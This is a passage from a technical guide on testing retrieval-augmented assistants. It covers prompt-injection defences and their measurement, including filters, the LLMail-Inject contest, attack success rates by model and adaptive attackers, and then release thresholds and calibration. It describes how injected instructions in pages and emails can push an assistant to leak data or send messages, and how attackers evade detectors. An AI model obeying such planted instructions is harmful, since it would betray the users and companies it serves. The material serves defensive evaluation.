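Guo and Wei also found that, of the attacks that still succeeded with the defences on, 49% used instructions in the visible body of the page, which cleaning deliberately leaves in place. On 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and product documentation, the three defences lowered the attack success rate from 22.7% to 4.3%, and from 28.9% to 5.4% when the attackers adjusted their text.

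An automatic detector decided whether each answer had followed the instruction, and people audited its decisions. In the audit, 92% of the answers the detector flagged had followed the instruction, and the detector caught 89% of all the answers that had. The text gives the size of the audit as 1,200 answers, but the four counts in its table add up to 1,400. The percentages match the counts, so the error may be only in the stated total.

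The detector's false alarms matter more when few attacks succeed. In the audit, it wrongly flagged 43 of the 840 answers (5%) in which the system had not followed the injected instructions. At that rate, it would report about 5% success even for a system that never followed them, which is as high as the 4.7% that remained with all three defences. The true rate could therefore be close to zero. But when people scored part of the final results, the averages moved by at most 0.8 points, which suggests that the detector raised fewer false alarms there than in the audit. Running it on answers to the harmless control pages would measure its false-alarm rate directly.

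The defences had some cost on clean pages. With page cleaning and character normalization together:

- Mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.462 to 0.450.
- nDCG for the top ten passages fell from 0.598 to 0.589.
- The share of questions that the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points.

Page cleaning added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and 154 milliseconds to the slowest responses. Normalization added 5 to 10 milliseconds. Guo and Wei call the overhead of all three defences negligible, but these figures don't include the citation rule. The rule may mean the system can answer fewer questions, as they acknowledge, and rewriting sentences must take some time. A company should measure both effects before it adopts all three.

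The generators were Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, which are now old. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models of that generation and 55.8% on GPT-4o, but 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The 24.9% in OpenRAG-Soc is therefore a poor estimate for a system built today. The ranking of the defences is more likely to hold for newer models, since cleaning removes text before any model reads it. But a developer can't assume that every newer model is safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs on GPT-5, 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano.

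### SearchInject's filter and its follow-up

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that screens retrieved pages before they enter the prompt. It scores the top 100 candidates for each question, quarantines any that look like attacks, and replaces them with the next pages in the ranking. The score combines relevance to the question, signs of search spam, and wording that resembles an instruction.

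Zhou and colleagues chose the filter's threshold on one set of questions, allowing it to quarantine at most 0.5% of clean candidates. They kept that threshold unchanged and tested 300 other questions about scientific claims, each with four kinds of planted page. With keyword search, the planted page reached the top ten in 1,129 of 1,200 cases (94%) without the filter and 190 (16%) with it. The reductions were similar for the two other retrievers. On a clean copy of the collection, the filter lowered nDCG by at most 0.002.

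The filter exceeded its limit on the new questions, quarantining 0.59% to 0.65% of clean candidates. The excess is small, but it shows that a filter can meet its limit on one set of questions and exceed it on another. The average also doesn't show whether the losses are concentrated. Zhou and colleagues warn that the filter might repeatedly quarantine pages from the same publisher. The overall rate could still be below 0.5% if the filter removed the leave policy every time somebody asked about leave.

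These results concern retrieval. To see whether the filter also prevented obedience, Zhou and colleagues took 104 cases in which the planted page had reached the top five without the filter. The filter removed the page in 83 of them. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, then answered with and without the filter, using two different prompts. Every combination of model and prompt gave the same result:

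| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 104 | 104 |
| Confirmed hijacks | 0 | 0 |
| Unresolved cases | 4 | 4 |

The models didn't follow the injected instructions even when they received them, so the follow-up could not show whether the filter reduces successful attacks. The scoring was also weak, because two planned human reviewers were unavailable and the researchers finalized the automatic checks after seeing preliminary labels. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim only that the filter reduces how often planted pages reach the model.

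### Why the undefended system must sometimes fail

Testers need to run the same attacks with the defence switched off, and some of them must succeed. Otherwise the attack success rate will be 0% whether or not the defence works.

Safeguards are harder to test on strong models because attacks may fail even without them. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed without safeguards, so safeguards could not improve the result. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so this test could show that the safeguards helped but were far from sufficient.

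Anthropic has also published results for its browser assistant with and without safeguards. On Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The older safeguards lowered the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, but a reader who didn't have the figure for the model alone might credit them with stopping 92% of attacks. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports browser rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

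If few attacks succeed without a filter, a small test provides little evidence of whether the filter works. With a baseline success rate of 2%, there is about a 13% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, so a filter that does nothing could appear to stop every attack. With a baseline of 25%, no successes in 100 attempts would be convincing evidence that something had changed.

As models improve, developers will more often run tests in which no injected instruction succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a different test by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks may also fail because they are already familiar. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that models are becoming more robust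 to known, fixed attacks.

If no attack on the leave assistant succeeds without the filter, testers can run the same documents through a weaker model. If that model follows the injected instructions, they are at least intact and readable, and the attacks failed because the stronger model resisted them. The company could then report how often the filter kept the planner out of the prompt, but it would need harder attacks to test whether the filter protects the model it plans to release.

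## Testing against attackers who adapt

In most of the tests above, the testers write their attack documents once, plant them and count the successes. If the hidden order in the holiday planner fails, a real attacker can keep rewording it and uploading the planner again. An adaptive test lets the testers do the same.

### Why a fixed list of attacks goes stale

A fixed list of attacks is useful for comparing versions of a system, because every version faces the same ones. But a good score means less over time. Once a list is public, developers can tune their filters to it and new models may train on its attacks, so a low attack success rate may show only that the attacks are familiar.

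The attacks in a list also tend to resemble each other. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) describes earlier injection benchmarks as sets of 100 to 1,000 attacks built largely from fixed templates. On such benchmarks for agents, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. When the researchers tried attacks written by hundreds of people, 22.8% succeeded against GPT-5.

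OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Scores on a saturated test are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones.

Fixed lists of attacks can also exaggerate progress. One of OpenAI's sets of jailbreak prompts consists of attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. Those models do badly on these prompts, so a new model can look much safer by comparison even if new attacks would defeat it.

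### What the attacker knows, sees and may try

The result of an adaptive test depends on three conditions that the testers set. The table shows how Abdelnabi and colleagues set them in a public contest and how a company might set them for the leave assistant.

| Condition | The LLMail-Inject contest | The leave assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How each defence worked and how emails reached the model, but not the developer's instructions or the exact name of the email tool | How the filter works and what staff usually ask about leave |
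| Feedback | Which steps each attempt had passed, but not the model's reply | Whether the retriever returned the planner, the filter flagged it and the model obeyed it |
| Budget | No penalty for failed attempts, in phases of eight and five weeks | 200 versions of the planner |

The contest's organizers disclosed the defences because real attackers can read the same public descriptions. A defence that works only while it is secret would look strong in a test where the attackers didn't know about it, but could fail soon after release.

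The right amount of feedback depends on which attacker the test simulates. An outsider who emails a planner to the personnel department may never learn what happened to it. An employee who can add files to the shared drive can also ask the assistant about leave, read the answer and change the file. Testers can give their attacker more feedback than a real one would get, which makes the result a cautious estimate, but they should say so.

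OpenAI reports its jailbreak test results for different numbers of attempts, and a model passes at *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. The automated attackers in these tests adjust their approach based on the model's replies, and they differ from the attackers that OpenAI used in training. A company that trains its filter on one tester's attacks should likewise have somebody else attack the final version.

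Adapting doesn't always help attackers much. In the OpenRAG-Soc benchmark, it raised their success rate against all three defences by only about one percentage point. Attackers with more feedback or a larger budget might have gained more.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject simulated an assistant that can read and send a user's email. Its 839 participants played outsiders emailing the user. They made 461,640 attempts, with 208,095 distinct attack prompts. To succeed, an attack email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

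The organizers varied how the emails reached the model:

| Level | What the user asked for | Emails the model read | Position of the attack email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of recent emails | The latest 2 | Second, always included |
| 2 | A summary of recent emails | The latest 10 | In the middle, always included |
| 3 | Information about a named project | The 10 most relevant | Depended on the retriever |
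| 4 | Information about a budget | The 10 most relevant | Depended on the retriever |

At level 4, the assistant also had to find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker. This level most closely resembles a leak of confidential data from a company's collection.

The contest used four defences. Three looked for attacks: a text classifier, a judge model and TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to find signs that it has drifted from the user's task. The fourth, spotlighting, marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. Some versions of the contest combined all four. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, a smaller open-weight model.

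In the first phase, about 362,000 of the 371,000 attack emails reached the model. That is a poor measure of how hard retrieval was, because levels 1 and 2 included every email automatically. At levels 3 and 4, participants also knew how the retrieval worked. An attacker who has to guess what questions staff will ask about leave would probably get fewer documents retrieved.

The organizers recorded what the model did even when a defence had detected the attack:

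| First phase | Undetected attacks | Detected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made the assistant use the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Also had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of all attempts succeeded completely. Detected attacks were much more likely to work on the model than undetected ones, which suggests that participants had to weaken an attack to disguise it. Part of the gap may also come from attempts against spotlighting alone, which faced no detector and, on Phi-3, nearly always failed when the model read ten emails.

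This link between detection and obedience matters when testers measure a filter and a model separately. The detectors missed about half of the attacks, and the model carried out 6.7% of all the attacks it read. Multiplying the two gives an estimated success rate of 3.3%, four times the actual rate of 0.8%. Testers should therefore measure how often the model carries out the attacks the filter missed.

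### Persistent teams and recorded attacks

The share of successful attempts depends partly on how people spent their time. A team that fails 500 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.2%, but it has still broken the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The table compares this share with the detectors' performance when the researchers later reran them on 25,323 recorded attacks from the first phase. All of these attacks had made the assistant use the email tool.

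| Defence | Teams that beat it (level 4, GPT-4o-mini) | Average attempts before a team's first success (level 4) | Recorded attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 55 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | | |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 | 76.1% |
| Judge model | 31.8% | 535 | 99.4% |
| All of them | 16.6% | | 99.7% (the three detectors) |

The judge model caught nearly every recorded attack, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. Most of the recorded attacks probably came from people who were working on an easier defence. A company that tested the judge only on recorded attacks would learn how well it handles them, but not whether somebody who studies it for a week can get past it. The organizers revised the judge's instructions between the two phases, so the two figures may not describe exactly the same version.

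The attempt counts exclude teams that never succeeded, and they vary widely. For the judge model at level 4, the standard deviation was 960 attempts, larger than the average, so a few teams must have needed thousands. A test limited to 50 attempts could easily miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find. A program can also make 500 attempts with much less effort than a person.

Surprisingly, teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had the least success at level 1, the retrieval setting where the model read only two emails and the attack was always one of them. Against the judge model, level 1 took an average of 677 attempts, compared with 225 at level 2. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that training a model to prioritise its instructions may work less well on long prompts. But teams may also have learned the contest at level 1 before moving on, and the attack email was in a different position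 at each level. This is a reason to test the leave assistant with as many passages as the released system will use.

### The second phase and later models

After the first phase, the organizers blocked the earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, updated the detectors and added new instructions for the model. They used only levels 1 and 2. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. The organizers made these changes together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

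The new attacks also affected some defences more than others. The original text classifier detected 60.4% of the recorded attacks from the first phase but only 42.5% of those from the second. An updated classifier's detection rate fell from 67.8% to 48.7%. The judge model's rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, while TaskTracker's, with the same model as before, rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. Wording that gets past a text classifier may not hide a change in the model's behaviour.

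Abdelnabi and colleagues then tried the recorded attacks on models that had not been part of the contest.

| Model | Success of LLMail-Inject attacks | Success of attacks in older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 0% to 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% | |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist injections | 32.0% | Below 5% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 22.8% | At most 0.2% |

The paper's abstract gives rates below 5% for these models on existing benchmarks, but the paper reports rates as high as 22% for GPT-4o. The comparison is strongest for SecAlign and GPT-5.

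These rates are far above the contest's 1%, partly because any unauthorized use of the email tool counted as a success, even if a detector would have stopped the email. The attacks had probably also worked already on some model, since only about 11% of the attempts in the first phase had made the assistant use the tool. On the other hand, nobody adapted the attacks to the new models. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often an attacker would succeed.

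To find out whether the contest could also produce new attacks, the researchers had GPT-5.4 summarize the successful strategies and write 500 new emails. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 had no chance to revise the failed emails, so these rates don't show how vulnerable either model is to a persistent attacker.

The contest's data is now public. The researchers suggest using it to train models and filters, and recommend splitting it by team and phase so that near copies of the same attack don't appear in both the training and test sets. As more systems are trained on the data, LLMail-Inject will become outdated as a test, like the lists it improved on.

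### Why the number of attempts must be stated

As in the earlier example of the 100 employees, if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A report that gives either figure should therefore also give the number of attempts.

Repeated attempts on a real model tend to succeed less often than this calculation predicts, as in CAISI's test. When Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares the measured rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

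| Attempts | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each | Opus 4.5, if independent | Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 99% | 63% |

After 100 attempts, the measured rate for Opus 4.5 is about the same as for a hypothetical model that fails on only 1% of attempts. Here too, some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others. An attacker who learns from failures could produce the opposite error, because later attempts would be better than the first. Testers should therefore allow the largest number of attempts they consider realistic, and also report the rates after fewer attempts.

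Testers should also state whether a success rate counts attempts or environments. For the browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers make 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. Suppose 13 of those 1,290 attempts had worked. The success rate per attempt would be about 1%. The rate per environment would be about 10% if every success came in a different environment, but under 2% if all 13 came in the same two. If they all came in the same two, a developer could fix most of the problem by finding out what those environments have in common.

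### What developers reported in late 2026

AI companies now publish results from prompt injection tests for many of their models, though the tests differ. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, include two very different figures.

The first comes from GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker. Its indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against the newer model. OpenAI also used automated attacks of this kind to train the newer model, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the attacker's methods.

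The second comes from Gray Swan, which tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks in coding, computer use and other tasks that require tools. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases on average, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states that Astra's safeguards were on but doesn't say whether Sol's were. The attacks came from contests held up to April 2026, so the attackers probably didn't design them for Astra. Allowing 15 attempts makes the test harder than allowing one, but it still doesn't test Astra against an attacker who is studying it.

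The 8.5% is also compatible with different levels of risk. If every goal had the same chance of success at each attempt, that chance would be about 0.6%, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at a goal would achieve it 45% of the time. If instead one goal in twelve was easy and the rest were impossible, the attacker would still succeed in only 8.5% of cases after 100 attempts. A company would need the results for each goal to know which case is closer to the truth.

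The table sets these results beside those for recent Claude models.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
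| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% with safeguards |

The coding figures come from VentureBeat, and the benchmark results for the two Claude models come from The Decoder. The rows for different companies may be based on different attacks or settings, so they don't show that Claude Opus 5 is four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra. Results for a single model also depend on the test. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, an adaptive attacker succeeded more often with one attempt in coding tasks than the benchmark's attacks did with 15.

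Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the document. If the Gray Swan benchmark is among them, the rate after 15 attempts should be around 2% or lower. But the card also describes circumstances in which the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5 and does not mention this exception.

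Cheaper models, which matter to a company that answers thousands of questions a day, have also improved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

Results for one kind of attack don't carry over to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed their instructions into the chat, but higher rates when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a retrieval-augmented system.

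They also do not carry over to the next model. Anthropic released another in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even an upgrade that improves resistance can change how a model treats the text in its prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where developers may need to adjust for differences from Opus 5. This could affect a leave assistant that puts retrieved passages into the user's message.

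All these results can help a company choose a generator. They don't include its retriever, its filter or its documents.

### The email challenge that leaked nothing

In a public challenge in 2026, people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak information. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. The result is encouraging, at least for this set-up, because many strangers can try more ideas than a small team of testers.

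How well an attack challenge tests a system against a determined attacker depends on how the attempts were distributed among participants. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat the judge model needed 506 attempts on average across the four levels. Twelve such teams would make about 6,000 attempts. If the same total came from a few thousand people sending two or three emails each, the challenge would test many first ideas but almost no persistence. Feedback also matters, because participants who get no useful reply can't tell whether an attack nearly worked or never reached the model.

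A public contest may also make attacks easier for the assistant to resist. The inbox is full of them, and a model that reads many suspicious emails together may become more cautious than it would be in normal use. In a company's shared drive, one altered planner sits among thousands of ordinary files.

Any upper limit on the success rate calculated from those 6,000 failures would apply only to the same kind of attempt on the same system. It would not cover a document that has to rank high for a question about leave, or an attacker who wants to plant a false deadline instead of extracting a secret. The challenge also can't show which part of the system stopped the attacks unless the same emails succeed against a version without its defences.

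## Setting thresholds and deciding on release

The leave assistant's developer now has scores for retrieval, coverage and grounding, and counts of successful attacks. To decide whether to release the assistant, the company has to choose what scores and how many successful attacks it will accept, preferably before anyone sees the results.

### Thresholds for claims, test cases and versions

A company needs separate thresholds for single passages or claims, for whole test cases, and for versions of the system. Suppose a judge gives every claim a support score from 0 to 1. The company could use these rules:

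| What the threshold applies to | Example rule |
|---|---|
| A passage or claim | A claim counts as supported if it scores at least 0.6 |
| A test case | An answer passes if at least 80% of its claims are supported |
| A system version | The company releases the version if at least 90% of the answers pass |

Changing one threshold changes what the others mean. If an answer's five claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.20, four reach a claim threshold of 0.6 and the answer passes. At a threshold of 0.75, only three do and the answer fails. If many answers contain a claim that scores near the threshold, a small change in the threshold can make the whole version fail, even though the assistant is the same. A target such as "90% grounded" is therefore incomplete without the claim and case thresholds.

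### Defaults in the platforms' documentation

Many developers start with the default in their software. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* describes a grounding score with a default pass mark of 0.5, although the example code uses 0.7 and a strict mode requires a perfect 1. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes judges that rate each answer from 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3.

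Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives a default threshold of 0.6, but it applies to citations for single claims. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a filter that blocks any live answer scoring below a value the customer chooses.

| Platform | What the threshold applies to | Range | Default or suggestion |
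|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEval | One answer | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Microsoft | One answer | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Google Cloud | The citations for one claim | 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| AWS | One live answer | 0 to 0.99 | 0.7 as a starting point for conversational answers and those that involve reasoning |

None of these documents explains where its threshold comes from, and none gives a pass mark for a whole version of the system. The thresholds aren't interchangeable, because they apply to different scores. AWS offers two versions of its check, and the stricter one gives lower scores to answers that contain reasonable inferences or conversational phrasing. AWS tells customers who switch between the two to retest their thresholds on their own data.

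DeepEval's default threshold is lenient, since an answer can pass when half of its claims are false. The earlier answer with an invented manager's extension had four supported claims out of five, so its score of 0.80 would pass at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 and fail only in strict mode. It might even score 1, because DeepEval defines a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved passages, and nothing in the leave policy contradicts the extension. But according to the FAQ in the same document, only supported claims count. A developer can find out which definition the software follows by running it on a few answers with known errors.

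### The current version and the cost of errors

The company can require a new version to score about as well as the current one, instead of using a default threshold. This reduces the effect of a judge that is too lenient or too strict, because the same judge scores both versions. But if each release may be 3 percentage points worse than the last, five releases can lose 15 points, so the company also needs a fixed minimum score.

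A third approach starts from the harm each kind of error would do. AWS gives the example of a finance application for customers, which may need a high threshold because it can tolerate few inaccuracies. A high threshold also makes the filter block more answers, including some good ones.

Decision theory makes this trade-off exact. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct, $C_w$ the cost of showing a wrong answer, and $C_h$ the cost of withholding a correct one. Showing the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_w$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $p\,C_h$. Showing it is cheaper when:

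$$p>\frac{C_w}{C_w+C_h}$$

If a wrong answer about leave is ten times as bad as needlessly sending an employee to the personnel department, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The formula works only if $p$ is a real probability, and a model's stated confidence often isn't. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested how much this matters. Three models answered multi-step questions and stated their confidence. A program accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.7. Otherwise it gave the model more evidence, up to three times, and withheld the answer if confidence never reached 0.7. Chhikara applied this threshold to the stated confidence and to a calibrated version, which replaced each stated level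 with the share of answers at that level that were correct in a separate set.

| Model and question set | Confidence | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | Stated | 99.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | Calibrated | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | Stated | 99.7% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | Calibrated | 7.3% | 45.5% |

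Calibration made the accepted answers more accurate for every model and question set, but on MuSiQue it withheld so many answers that the share of all questions answered correctly fell. At a calibrated threshold of 0.7, at least 70% of accepted answers should be correct, but only 45.5% of Mistral's were. Chhikara had calibrated the scores on answers given without evidence, using both question sets together. After three rounds of evidence, the calibrated scores were less accurate than the stated ones for all three models. Developers should therefore calibrate on answers produced the same way as the ones they will judge. Chhikara recommends choosing the threshold on separate data, with an explicit penalty for each error.

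The harm that different errors can do also matters when a company chooses between whole versions of a system. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from medical guidelines and runs offline on an Android device. Ren chose Gemma 4 over the small model Gemma 3n, although with the same prompt Gemma 3n gave 35% of the key facts in the experts' reference answers and Gemma 4 gave 28%. A judge marked 11 of Gemma 3n's 312 answers as dangerous, but only one of Gemma 4's.

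A second model reviewed the answers flagged as dangerous. It confirmed about 10 of Gemma 3n's 11 and classified Gemma 4's as a false alarm, though no clinician has checked these verdicts. A release rule based only on the average share of key facts would have led to the release of the more dangerous model. A company can avoid this by setting a separate limit for severe errors.

### Conformal calibration

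Conformal calibration uses labelled cases to find a cut-off that holds a chosen error rate. To filter passages, a developer collects $n$ passages that people have labelled as correct and sorts their retrieval scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at position $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 correct passages and an error rate of 10%, it is the tenth-lowest score. The result is a guarantee:

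$$P(\text{score}\ge\text{cut-off}\mid\text{the passage is correct})\ge 1-\alpha$$

A new correct passage then has at least a 90% chance of reaching the generator. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it does assume that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. New kinds of question, a different retriever or a reorganized collection can break this assumption. An attacker can also break it by planting a passage chosen because it scores well.

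Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tried the method on 13 question sets. They took the top ten passages from a keyword search and removed those below the cut-off. They set the error rate at 10%, so about 90% of questions would keep at least one passage if the method worked as intended. The table shows some of the results. GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were consistent.

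| Question set | Questions that kept at least one passage | Consistent answers without the filter | Consistent answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 94.8% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| Electronics manuals (EManual) | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| Financial tables and text (TAT-QA) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

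Filtering helped in the first two rows and hurt in the other three. In the financial sets, the retriever often failed to put any correct passage in the top ten. The calibration used only correct passages the retriever had found, so it did not represent questions where the retriever failed. The filter also removed every passage for 39% of the TAT-QA questions. Geissler and colleagues suggest measuring the share of questions left with at least one passage before relying on the guarantee.

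When the assumption holds, the procedure used by Geissler and colleagues guarantees that at least 90% of correct passages reach the cut-off. They also describe this as a guarantee that 90% of the passages above the cut-off are correct, which their procedure does not support.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits how often a system accepts bad claims. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, used it for a system that answers questions in Bangla about the Bangladesh Labour Act. Each claim gets a trust score, which depends on whether the cited passage exists, whether it contains the quoted words, how the system found it, and how confident the model is. The software then picks the lowest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies:

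$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here $\hat R(\tau)$ is the false-accept rate on $n$ labelled claims. The second term makes the rule stricter when there are few labels. For a 10% limit, the false-accept rate must be at most 9.1% with 100 labelled claims and 5.5% with 20. With fewer than nine labelled claims, no threshold qualifies, so the system rejects every claim.

On 500 test questions, the false-accept rate was 8.1%, within the 10% limit. When a language model decided directly which claims to accept, the rate was 14.7%. But the guarantee holds only if the labelled claims resemble those in real use, which Faria and colleagues assumed but did not check. Like a grounding score, the trust score can't detect a planted falsehood.

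### The Zanzibar assistant and the search for a cut-off

Calibration can't help much if the score is a poor predictor of which passages are useful. The Zanzibar assistant sometimes gave worse answers with retrieved text than without it, so Ren looked for a similarity score below which the assistant should ignore the text. A large language model had graded 6,228 pairs of questions and passages for relevance.

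A randomly chosen relevant passage had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one only 72% of the time, below the 80% that Ren cites as a rule of thumb for a usable cut-off. Another rule, which compared the top passage's score with those of the other retrieved passages, was right only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the next table, a passage counts as useful only if its content was complete and specific, which was true of about one in five passages.

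| Similarity cut-off | Passages kept | Useful share of those kept | Share of all useful passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41% | 24% |

None of the cut-offs in the table is good enough to use as a filter. The lowest keeps nearly all the useful passages, but about three quarters of what it keeps is not useful. The highest loses three quarters of the useful passages, and most of what it keeps is still not useful.

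A conformal cut-off with a 10% error rate would be close to 0.50, since that keeps 90% of the useful passages. Even if this guarantee held exactly, the filter would do little good, so a developer should check how well the score separates good cases from bad ones before calibrating a threshold.

In a run of 300 questions with Gemma 3n, similarity also did no better than guessing at predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer. A perfect rule for when to use the retrieved text would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%, so a better signal would be useful. Ren suggests looking for one in the generator, for example in how consistent its answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

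### A release gate with four outcomes

A release gate combines the separate test results into one decision. AGO, the gate built by Zeloni and colleagues, gives each test case one of four outcomes. Each check has a mode that determines whether the gate blocks a case that fails the check, sends it to a person for review, or only records the failure. Some checks block failing cases whatever their mode.

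| Outcome | When a case gets it | Example for the leave assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | The case passes every check that counts | The answer gives five days and 31 March and cites the current policy |
| Manual review | A check in review mode fails, or the judge returns an invalid score | The judge returns text where the gate expects a number |
| Block | A check in blocking mode or on the fixed list fails | The answer relies on the replaced policy |
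| Not evaluable | The case has no results at all | The test software crashed before it ran any check |

The fixed list includes missing passages, the wrong source or document version, leaked personal data or secrets, and signs of prompt injection. Checking the document version is useful for the leave assistant because an answer based on the old policy can still get a perfect grounding score.

Zeloni and colleagues never count missing evidence as a pass. They don't replace an invalid judge score with zero, because a zero caused by a software fault would look the same as one given to a terrible answer. They also don't average only the available results, because leaving out missing cases can make a version look better than it is. At first, the judge's scores can only trigger a review. They can block a case only after the judge has done well enough on a golden set.

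The gate then combines the cases. One blocked case blocks the version, and one case in review or without results sends it to a person. A version gets through automatically only if every case passes. With 100 cases and a 2% chance that each one needs review, about 87% of versions would need a person's attention, so in practice the gate mostly sorts problems for human reviewers, as Zeloni and colleagues intend.

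The rule that any sign of injection blocks the release needs an accurate detector. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless cases, a test with 200 harmless cases has a 63% chance of at least one false block. Harmless company documents can look like attacks, so someone should confirm the finding before the company abandons a release.

### The probability that the new version is worse

Suppose the company requires 90% of answers to pass, and the new version of the leave assistant passes 46 cases out of 50, or 92%. It has met the threshold, but 50 cases leave a lot of room for luck. AGO starts by treating every true pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 46 passes and 4 failures, the probability distribution for the true rate is:

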